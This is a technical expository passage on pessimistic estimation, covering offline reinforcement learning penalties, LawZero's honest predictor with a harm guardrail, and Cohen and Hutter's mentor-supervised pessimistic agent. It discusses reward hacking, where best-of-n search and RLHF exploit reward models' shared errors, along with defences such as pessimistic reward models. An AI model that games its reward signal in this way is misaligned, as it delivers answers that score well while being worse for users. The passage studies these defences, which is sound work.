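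They add that cautious behaviour reveals little about the beliefs behind it. Someone may take more precautions because they think the danger is more likely or would do more harm, or because they are more confident that one kind of error is worse than the other. Any mixture of these beliefs can produce the same behaviour.

McKay and Efferson do allow biased beliefs a role, but only if something limits the capacity for accurate belief. A listener who knows exactly when a sound will arrive can get ready early without a biased estimate. If the brain cannot estimate arrival times accurately, perhaps because the circuitry would require too many resources, estimates that run early are better than estimates that run late or scatter in both directions. McKay and Efferson do not specify what the limit might be.

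The same condition helps decide whether to bias an AI component. A designer who can build an accurate estimator and set the decision threshold gains nothing from distorting the estimates for a single decision. Distorting them may help if the designer can't do one of these, for example because the threshold is in another company's software. Lowering the output of a component that already estimates too high is calibration, which makes the estimates more accurate and needs no later correction.

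Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tested both mechanisms with 670 people in Zurich. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that red had a one-third chance. Each got a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, either mistake cost 6 Swiss francs, while in others, guessing blue when the state was red cost 12. Doubling the cost of that mistake raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%.

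The threshold formula explains most of this jump without any change in belief. A red hint raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%. With equal costs, that is still below the 50% threshold, so an ideal player working alone would always guess blue. Doubling the cost lowers the threshold to 33%, so the ideal player would follow the hint and guess red about 47% of the time.

Efferson and colleagues also tried to bias beliefs directly. In some sessions, they described payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments from an unspecified "we", hoping to trigger a supposed human tendency to see hidden agents behind events. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses. This is only weak evidence against biased beliefs because, as they acknowledge, the wording may have failed to trigger the bias.

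The paper also models people who choose one after another, each seeing a private hint and the earlier choices. When people read the hints with a mild bias, their beliefs usually moved towards the truth but did not settle on it. Only a strong bias consistently moved beliefs in the wrong direction. By contrast, the unequal costs, even when small, strongly affected choices whatever people believed.

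### Betting against a biased estimator

An accurate estimate has a further advantage when an adversary can choose which decisions the system faces. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024), in *The Perils of Overreaction*, study an agent that starts with a known prior belief, privately receives evidence and updates its belief by a rule that may be wrong. An adversary who knows the rule but not the evidence then offers the agent a menu of bets, and the agent may refuse them all.

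When an adversary chooses which bets to offer an agent, the direction of the agent's error provably matters. If any piece of evidence moves the agent's belief further than it should, the adversary can design a bet that loses the agent money on average, and can make the loss as large as they like by raising the stakes. If the agent's belief always moves in the right direction but never too far, no menu of bets can make it lose on average.

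A fixed downward shift in a probability estimate amounts to overreaction when the news is bad. Suppose a plan starts with a 70% chance of success, and the evidence is equally likely to move this to 60% or 80%. After subtracting 1 from the log-odds, the system estimates 36% or 60% instead. The adversary offers a bet that pays 1 unit if the plan fails and costs 1 unit if it succeeds. After bad news, the system accepts because the bet appears to be worth 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 units, but its actual expected value is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. After good news, the system declines the bet, so it doesn't recover this loss.

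Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that, when the distortion depends only on the accurate figure, the agent is safe only if it never moves too far from its prior, whatever its prior and evidence. The distorted figure must therefore always lie between the prior and the accurate figure. Since the prior could be just above or just below the accurate figure, no distortion of this kind is safe.

In practice, the pessimistic system loses only when it can act on the prediction that something will fail, as the engineers did when they replaced the pump, so the danger is narrower than the theorem suggests. If the system can only carry out a plan or wait, its pessimism makes it pass up good plans but never makes it accept one that would lose on average according to the accurate figures. Correcting the estimate before acting also removes the weakness, but a designer who reuses a pessimistic estimate for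 new decisions may reintroduce the weakness without noticing.

### LawZero's honest predictor

The research organisation LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has made the most developed case for keeping the estimate accurate. In 2025 Bengio and co-workers proposed a "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without having goals in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally.

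The proposal by Bengio and colleagues centres on a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior belief and a fixed set of data. They call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on the effects the answers would have. The predictor may learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but its training must never reward or penalise it for them.

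The caution goes into a guardrail separate from the predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail gets the predictor's estimates of the chance of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, the guardrail blocks it. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so a guardrail set at 0.5 blocks the answer.

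In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give a non-technical explanation of why they want the estimator itself to be neutral. By their definition, a classifier trained in the standard way has no goal, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class has a preference. The pessimistic estimator closely resembles the second classifier, because training a classifier with failures weighted 2.72 times as heavily as successes lowers its log-odds of success by 1.

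A fixed preference of this kind does not look dangerous in itself, but it matters to LawZero because the safety argument assumes that training aims only at the posterior. According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many separate queries. Few randomly initialised predictors would do this, and training that ignores consequences does not directly favour those that do.

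Their example is a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. The guardrail would have to miss all 10,000. If 1% of comparable predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. This is only an illustration, and they do not assume independence. In practice, one wrong idea about what harms people could cause thousands of these mistakes together. Their theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss at the start, and the most that training could multiply this share. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice, so the theorem mainly shows what a designer would need to establish.

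The argument is also weaker against pessimism than against other distortions. The theorem does not cover a predictor that deliberately overestimates harm, because that predictor's target is no longer the posterior. But LawZero's concern is that harm will be underestimated, and pessimism errs in the opposite direction.

The guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, as does any design that relies on waiting. Bengio and colleagues also point out that many acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the chance of harm starts at 1 in 10,000, and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds by 0.05, far below the guardrail's limit of 0.5. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5 and the chance of harm reaches about 1.5%. Cautious thresholds can therefore let through far too much risk, just as cautious estimates can compound into far too much caution. Bengio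 and colleagues suggest setting a risk budget for the whole deployment and dividing it among the releases, but leave the details to future work.

### When plausible theories disagree

An honest predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data, and LawZero's guarantee does not cover harm from such mistakes. The best argument for distorting the estimate starts from this problem, and comes partly from the same researchers. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can give too little weight to the one member who correctly foresees harm.

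Suppose nine of ten equally plausible theories put the chance of harm at 1%, and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, the same as if all ten had put it at 6.9%. Any threshold on the average treats these two cases alike, but an estimator that reports the highest figure from any plausible theory gives 60% in the first and 6.9% in the second. Distorting the estimate is therefore not equivalent to changing the threshold here, because the cautious figure cannot be calculated from the average alone. The equivalence also fails for a penalty that grows where data are scarce.

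For a single decision, the average is still the right figure to put into the threshold formula if the theories' weights are right. The cautious figure is useful when a designer doubts the weights or wants a guarantee about the true risk, not just the average.

To get such a guarantee, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their probability given the data. They keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is small enough, the true theory probably stays in the set at all times, and the highest risk estimate in the set is then never below the true risk. But α may have to be tiny. If the true theory started with a probability of 1%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005. With α that small, the set is likely to contain some theory that predicts harm from almost anything.

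In a simple game used to test the method, a player repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn rewards, but any reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that kills the player and ends the game. Over 10,000 games, guardrails with a very small α blocked nearly every choice, so the player seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the player often died. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as an ordinary threshold on the average estimate, sometimes with less reward and more deaths, and sometimes the reverse. The ordinary threshold prevented all deaths when it was strict and allowed many when it was loose.

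The game favoured averaging because the player's initial weights matched the way the computer generated each game. The argument for the cautious figure is strongest when the weights are wrong, a case the experiment did not test. Even then, the component can report the accurate figure alongside the cautious one, and the rule for acting can require both a low average and a tolerable worst case.

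## Setting the pessimism by how much data there is

An estimator can be right on average about every option and still be too optimistic about the one it recommends. Suppose a planner compares 100 options that are all truly worth 0, and measures each with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the 100 averages about 2.5, because it is the one with the largest upward error. This overestimate grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 with 10 options to about 3.2 with 1,000.

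Unequal amounts of data make this worse. The standard deviation of an average of n measurements is proportional to 1/√n, so the estimate for an option tried once is ten times as noisy as the estimate for one tried 100 times. The highest estimate therefore tends to belong to an option with little data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this "spurious correlation", because the choice and the error in the estimate come from the same data.

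More data does not necessarily help. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options, worth 1 and 0, where the records contain one trial of the worthless option and the rest are of the good one. It proves that picking the option with the higher average chooses the worthless one at least 7.5% of the time, however many records there are. With many records the figure is about 16%, which is the chance that one noisy trial of an option worth 0 comes out above 1.

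### The lower confidence bound

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty from each option's average, with a larger penalty for options with less data, and pick the option with the highest result. If the penalty is large enough, the result is a lower confidence bound, which the true value probably exceeds.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple penalty for results that always lie between 0 and 1. The average of n independent trials differs from the true mean by more than b with a probability of at most 2 × exp(−2nb²). Setting this probability to 5% and solving for b gives

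b = √(ln 40 / 2n), or about 1.36/√n.

| Option | Trials | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Option B has the higher average, but the rule picks A. B succeeded in three of its four trials, and an option that succeeds half the time would do at least that well in 31% of four-trial samples. If B kept its average of 0.75, it would overtake A after 50 trials.

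With many options, some of these bounds will fail by chance. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) therefore puts the number of options inside the logarithm, so that all the bounds probably hold at once. For two options, this lowers the bounds only slightly, to 0.55 and 0.01.

Rashidinejad and colleagues first show how badly picking the option with the highest average can do. In their example, the best option always pays 0.5, while each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If the records contain one trial each of ten of these worse options, there is a 94% chance that at least one paid 1, giving it a higher average than the best option. More generally, they prove that for any number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best option is expected to supply at least 91% of the records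 and picking the highest average still loses almost 0.3 per choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The lower bound rule does much better on such problems. Suppose every average is within its penalty of the true value. Then the best option's true value is at most its lower bound plus twice its penalty. The chosen option's lower bound is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at least its own lower bound. So the rule loses at most twice the best option's penalty. The other options' penalties don't affect this limit, however little data there is on them.

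Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the loss using a coverage coefficient, C*, which for a single choice is 1 divided by the best option's expected share of the records. With N records, the loss is at most of the order of √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose there are 10 options and 10,000 records, and loss is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best option supplies half of the records, then by their full formula the loss is at most 0.07 with a probability of at least 90%. If it supplies only 1%, the limit rises to 0.49, which is nearly useless.

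When the best option supplies more than half of the records, picking the most common option has an error that falls exponentially with N, much faster than the lower bound rule's. A very large penalty makes the lower bound rule imitate the most common choice in this way, and a zero penalty makes it pick the option with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting gives the best possible rate both when the best option supplies more than half of the records and when it supplies less. This conflict disappears, up to logarithmic factors, when the system chooses an option for each of two or more distinct situations.

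### What the penalty gives up

If B in the table really is the better option, the guarantee is uninformative, because twice B's penalty is 1.36, which is more than the whole scale. The system keeps choosing A, and in offline learning it never tries B again, so it gets no new data that could correct the mistake. Systems that gather their own data often add a bonus to options with few trials instead, which makes them try B. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty is this exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Leaving a pessimistic penalty in a system that collects its own data may therefore stop it from collecting the data that would reduce the penalty.

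B may even be the better bet. Suppose that, before any trials, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely for each option. Bayes' rule then gives an expected success rate of 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B. If this assumption is right, B is the better choice for a single decision, and the overestimate from selection disappears because the estimates already allow for luck. The lower bound rule gives up some expected value in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a starting assumption.

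Adding the penalty back after the choice removes the pessimism, but it can also bring back the overestimate from selection. An overseer who adds 0.04 back to A's bound gets its average of 0.60, which 1,000 trials support well. In the example of the 100 worthless options, however, equal data means equal penalties, so the rule picks the same lucky option as before, and adding its penalty back restores the estimate of 2.5. To get an unbiased figure for the winner, the overseer can run new trials of that option alone and ignore the old ones.

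### Pessimistic value iteration

In a sequence of actions, an early choice is only as good as the choices that follow it, so an overestimate at a late step can mislead the system from the start. Jin and colleagues extend the penalty to sequences with a method called pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step:

1. At the last step, estimate from the records the reward for each action in each situation.
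2. Subtract a penalty for each pair of situation and action, larger where the records are thin. Raise any negative result to zero, and cap any result above the most the system could still earn.
3. In each situation, choose the action with the highest penalised figure, and use that figure as the value of the situation.
4. Move back one step. Estimate each action's reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, using the penalised values from the later step. Then repeat from 2.

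Suppose a robot chooses the left or right corridor, then opens a door and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The records contain 900 trips to the left with an average reward of 0.70, and nine to the right with an average of 0.90. Subtracting the penalty of 1.36/√n gives a value of 0.65 for the left door and 0.45 for the right. At the first step, the method subtracts the penalties again to allow for uncertainty about where each corridor leads. The left corridor is then worth 0.61 and the right 0, so the robot goes left. Without the penalties, it would have gone right.

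The method applies a penalty at every step, so caution compounds here much as it does when risk assessors multiply cautious factors. Jin and colleagues therefore guarantee that, if every penalty is at least as large as the error it is meant to cover, the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties incurred by the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation). In the example, that sum is 0.09 if left is really best, so the robot loses at most 0.18. If right is best, the sum is 0.91, and the bound of 1.82 is again too large to be useful.

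Jin and colleagues assume only that the records come from the same environment the system will face, and that each recorded result depends only on the situation and the action taken. The records don't have to cover every action, and they can come from people who changed their methods as they went along. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no method could do much better with the same data.

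### Conservative Q-learning

Pessimistic value iteration needs an explicit penalty for every situation and action. If the situations are camera images, almost every one occurs only once in the records, so counting trials is useless. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a neural network so that its estimates are low for actions that are rare in the records.

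The network learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. In ordinary Q-learning, the training target for a recorded action is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the action the network rates highest in the next situation. That action may never appear in the records. If the network overrates it, no trial corrects the mistake, and training passes the error back to the estimates for earlier situations.

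Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective. In its most common form, the network minimises

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ × (Q − target)²

averaged over the records. The sum runs over all possible actions in the situation.

The squared term comes from ordinary Q-learning and keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to their targets. The term log Σ exp Q(s, a) is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the estimates, especially the highest ones. Subtracting the average Q of the recorded actions raises the estimates for those actions. The number α sets the weight of the two terms in brackets.

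Suppose a situation has three possible actions, with estimates of 1, 1 and 5, and the records contain only the first. The smooth maximum is 5.04, so the bracket equals 4.04. About 96% of the downward pressure falls on the third action, which has the highest estimate but no data. The first action receives about 2% of the downward pressure and all of the upward pressure. If training lowers the third estimate to 1, the bracket shrinks to 1.10.

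Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the value the network gives to a policy, averaged over the actions the policy would take, is probably no higher than the policy's true value. Estimates for individual actions can still be too high, because part of the objective pushes up the values of common actions. Dropping that part gives a lower bound for every action, but makes the estimates much lower overall.

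The penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not directly on their number. For a policy that always takes one particular action in a situation, the theory gives a penalty at that step of α × (1/share − 1). An action that makes up 90% of the records for that situation gets a penalty of 0.11α, while one that makes up 10% gets 9α. With more data, a smaller α is enough for the guarantee, but unless someone lowers it, a rare action keeps its large penalty even after thousands of trials.

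To test the bound, Kumar and colleagues compared the predicted values with the rewards obtained on three sets of records from a simulated one-legged robot. Conservative Q-learning underestimated by 7 to 43 points, and the version without the upward pressure by 23 to 157. A common alternative, which trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, overestimated by about 2,500 to 885,000 points with 20 Q-functions and by up to 26 trillion with two. Taking the lowest of several estimates is therefore not pessimistic if all of them are too high.

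The low estimates also led to better behaviour, especially when the records mixed good and bad policies and the system had to work out which parts to follow. On a mixture of random and expert records for the same robot, conservative Q-learning scored 110.5, where 100 is about expert level, while none of the other methods scored above 11.1. On purely expert records it scored 109.9, only slightly more than the 109.0 achieved by imitating the records.

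The pessimism in conservative Q-learning is harder for an overseer to correct than a penalty calculated from counts. With the lower bound rule, the penalty can be printed beside each estimate. In conservative Q-learning, the penalty is mixed into the network's weights, so the overseer has to measure it to know its exact size for a particular action. A later variant, Cal-QL, stops the estimates from falling too low so that the system can go on learning from new experience.

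### How much data the guarantees need

Theorists have largely settled how much data pessimistic methods need in the simplest setting, where the situations and actions are finite. C* is the largest ratio between how often a situation-action pair would occur under the best policy and how often it occurs in the records. If a pair would occur 20% of the time under the best policy but makes up 0.1% of the records, C* is at least 200.

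For S situations, Chen and colleagues give the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors, as

S × C* / ((1 − γ)³ × ε²).

Halving the permitted error takes four times as many records, and making good actions ten times rarer takes ten times as many. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the system looks about ten times as far ahead, takes a thousand times as many records. No method can do better by more than logarithmic factors, at any level of accuracy.

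The result depends on a newer, better penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, which uses how much the outcomes vary in the records as well as the range of possible values. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. If an action nearly always leads to equally good situations, a few trials justify a small penalty. The bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 had the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the third, so at γ = 0.9 it required a hundred times as many records.

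C* depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. The method runs without knowing C*, but a designer can't use the formula to check how far a trained system is from the best possible one. The designer can instead use the pessimistic estimate, which Chen and colleagues prove is probably no higher than the true value of the learned policy. A hospital could compare this estimate with the results of its current treatment before changing anything.

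These results assume independent records, and Chen and colleagues note that such complete answers exist only for relatively basic settings. Kumar and colleagues prove their bounds for tables, linear models and some kinds of neural network, but not for deep networks in general. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work since 2018, Steier (2025) identifies coverage as the main constraint on offline learning. If the records never contain something the best policy does, C* is infinite, and no method can reliably find that policy without further assumptions. Steier recommends estimating coverage before deployment and, where it is poor, waiting for more data before deploying the system. Steier also reports that theorists poorly understand what happens when the true values lie outside the family of functions the model can represent.

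### Reward models and the best of n answers

Language models raise the same selection problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A simpler method, called best-of-n, generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Both methods favor high-scoring answers, including some that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

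*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in the true quality of the chosen answers, beyond a certain amount of search, while their scores keep rising. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n suffers from this when n is large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the extra answers more cautiously, and its performance provably does not get worse as n grows.

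A reward model has no count of trials for a new answer, so researchers have looked for other signs that a score is unreliable.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

One such sign is disagreement. Developers can train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they differ. They might use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for the spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula:

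pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

Here r is a single model's score, and a smaller β means more pessimism. Suppose four reward models score an answer at 2 and a fifth scores it at −2. The table compares this answer with one that all five models score at 1.2.

| Rule | Four scores of 2, one of −2 | Five scores of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Formula with β = 10 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
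| Formula with β = 1 | −0.46 | 1.2 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.2 |

When β is large, the formula is close to the average score minus 1/(2β) times the variance. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. A designer who uses one of the simpler rules therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how pessimistic to be.

None of these rules helps when the models make the same mistake. If all five give 2 points to an answer that deserves −2, they don't disagree, and every rule returns 2. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this in practice when it compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed of their final training with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Ensembles resisted reward hacking better than single models, and the separately pretrained ones did best, but neither kind eliminated it because all the members shared some errors.

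Later theory explains the pattern. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), if the reward models are unbiased and their errors are independent, the loss from using an ensemble of n models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But developers often fine-tune all the models from the same base model, which can give them correlated errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 77% of a single model's typical error, and averaging 100 still leaves 71%. With independent errors, the figures would be 45% and 10%.

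*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the error of an ensemble of AI judges into a part they all share and one specific to each judge. Disagreement among the judges reflects only the specific part. A search for high scores will therefore tend to end at answers that all the judges overrate, where the penalty for disagreement is smallest. A designer can reduce the shared part by using models with different pretraining and different human data, but needs some judgment from outside the ensemble to measure it.

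### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to conservative Q-learning. It starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it against the search that will later exploit it. In each round, a language model generates several answers to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the answer the current reward model scores highest, relative to a reference answer. A second term keeps the reward model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

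Developers usually limit reward hacking by penalising the language model for moving far from its starting point. Xu and colleagues argue that this penalty is too crude, because some very different answers are good. They used the pessimistic reward model to train a language model without the penalty. The language model moved far from the data and still summarised forum posts about as well as current methods, or better.

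On the same task, they also measured how often a summary chosen by best-of-n beat one written by a person. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the pessimistic one raised the rate from 32.0% to 39.2%, but the human summary still won most comparisons. Their guarantee, which resembles those for offline learning, is that the chosen answers are about as good as those any other reward model would choose, provided the data cover the kind of answers that model would pick.

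### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unusual answers without retraining the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network does this badly on unusual answers, so they subtract its error, multiplied by a constant, from the reward score. The method needs no new human judgments.

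The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to generate up to 512 answers per question. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct when each was chosen from 512. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
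| Reward score alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward score alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% as the number of answers grew. This turn from rising to falling accuracy defines reward hacking. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

Choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward score (the last row) did almost as well as the lower bound on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward score to the penalty halved the accuracy. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model fails on problems much harder than those it was trained on. In such cases, the reward estimate is poor and nearly all the benefit comes from the penalty, as it does when a very large penalty turns the lower bound rule into imitation.

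The penalty also measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong. In one example, a long but wrong answer to a problem about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by reward score and 996th after the penalty. Yu and colleagues suspect that the penalty was large because the answer ignored the required format. A wrong answer in the right format could escape the penalty, and a correct answer by an unusual method could receive a large one. A network that reproduced the features more accurately gave slightly worse results, because it also learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers.

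Pessimism can also be too strong here. Yu and colleagues criticise the method of Huang and colleagues for holding back all unusual answers, including those that are better than usual. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another variant that provably eliminates reward hacking, but acknowledges that this variant may be too conservative in practice.

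### Constant offsets and varying penalties

All these methods depend on the penalty being different for different options, because a constant offset, like the fixed shift in log-odds, never changes a ranking. With estimates x(A) and x(B) and penalties b(A) and b(B), A beats B when

x(A) − x(B) > b(A) − b(B).

If the penalties are equal, they cancel and the option with the higher estimate wins. Option A, with 1,000 trials, has an estimate 0.15 lower than that of the option with 4 trials, but its penalty is 0.64 lower (0.04 against 0.68), so A wins. Many reward models also depend only on differences, because they predict people's preferences from the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to every answer's score changes none of their predictions, so pessimism in such a model is useful only if it lowers some answers' scores more than others.

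The offset has to be the same for each option's total reward. Suppose a three-step plan earns 2.0 in total and a ten-step plan earns 2.5. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward at every step leaves 1.7 and 1.5, so the shorter plan now ranks higher. Lowering every reward by the same amount therefore penalises longer plans, whether or not they have less data behind them.

A varying penalty also needs a more detailed record. An overseer can undo a constant offset with a single number. For A and B, they need either each option's penalty or its number of trials and the formula. If they know only that the average penalty is 0.36 and add that to both bounds, they get 0.92 for A and 0.43 for B, both wrong by about 0.32.

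## Planning for the worst plausible world

A penalty based on the number of trials works when the same situation keeps coming up. In an open-ended world, an agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, and nobody has records of the worst things that could happen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) therefore apply pessimism to whole world-models. Their agent considers every world-model that is still reasonably plausible and picks the plan that does best in the worst of them.

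### Choosing a plan

The agent starts with a prior weight for each world-model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes results. Before each action it goes through four steps:

1. Rank the world-models by their current weight.
2. Keep them, from the top down, until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets.
3. For each policy, find its lowest value in any of the world-models kept.
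4. Follow the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose three world-models remain, and the agent is comparing a novel plan with a familiar one.

| World-model | Weight | Value of novel plan | Value of familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |

With β = 0.5, A is enough on its own, and the agent picks the novel plan. With β = 0.9, A's weight falls short, so the agent adds B, bringing the total weight to 0.95. The novel plan's worst value is now 0.2 and the familiar plan's is 0.5, so the agent picks the familiar plan. An agent that averaged over all three world-models would pick the novel plan, which averages 0.75 compared with 0.575 for the familiar plan.

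β is a coarse control. Every setting below 0.80 gives the same choice here, and 0.80 itself reverses it. An overseer who knows the weights could later correct the familiar plan's figure from 0.5 to 0.575 without changing the choice.

### Asking the mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it might never learn that a better plan is safe. Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose an action for it. The agent weighs several mentor-models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor behaves, and updates them whenever the mentor acts.

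At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model in proportion to their weights and calculates the value the mentor's policy would have in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero, which happens when every policy earns no reward in at least one plausible world.

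In the example with β = 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.5. Suppose the mentor's policy is worth 0.7 in A and at most 0.5 in B and C, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent draws A 80% of the time, and the random amount has a 10% chance of being below 0.2, so the agent has an 8% chance of asking. If later evidence rules out B and C, the pessimistic value rises to 0.9 and the agent stops asking.

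### What the theorems promise

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, and the chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Part of the reason is that all the world-models the agent keeps make predictions that converge on the truth. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's true policy is among its mentor-models, and that the rewards people actually give always exceed some small positive number. The results set no limit on how long the agent might take to match the mentor.

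The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If β is high enough, then with high probability the mentor, not the agent, is the first to cause such an event, if it happens at all. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. They need only assume that a computer could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory, and that the agent's set of world-models includes every one computable within similar limits.

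The proof relies on a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin's weight remains a fixed fraction of the true model's weight. If β is high enough to keep the twin in the set, any action that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or hands the choice to the mentor.

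The theorem puts the probability of this good behaviour at

1 − (1 − β) / w or more,

where w is the twin's prior weight. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999, and β = 0.99 guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help by raising the weight of the true model. But it can't raise the twin's weight relative to the true model's. If the twin is a thousandth as plausible as the truth, a 99% guarantee still needs a β of at least 0.99999.

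The event has to happen as soon as the agent acts. Starting something that will probably kill people next year also counts as an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the limits allow. The theorem also treats good and bad unprecedented events the same way, so an agent this cautious would be as unlikely to discover an unprecedented cure by its own action as to cause an unprecedented disaster.

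### Why nobody can run this agent

The agent is an idealisation, but Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it by working through every possible history up to a planning horizon. With ten actions, ten observations and two rewards, each step has 200 possible outcomes. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.01, the algorithm plans 459 steps ahead and must work through about 10¹⁰⁵⁶ histories.

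A smaller set of world-models would make the calculation easier, but it would probably not include the true one. According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it, so it is often unrealistic to assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Aryal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that when the true model is missing, ordinary Bayesian methods can become confident in something false. People and other AI systems make this likely, because they may anticipate the agent's actions and change their behaviour. Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but they don't assume that one of their models is exactly true.

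### Training inside an adversary's world

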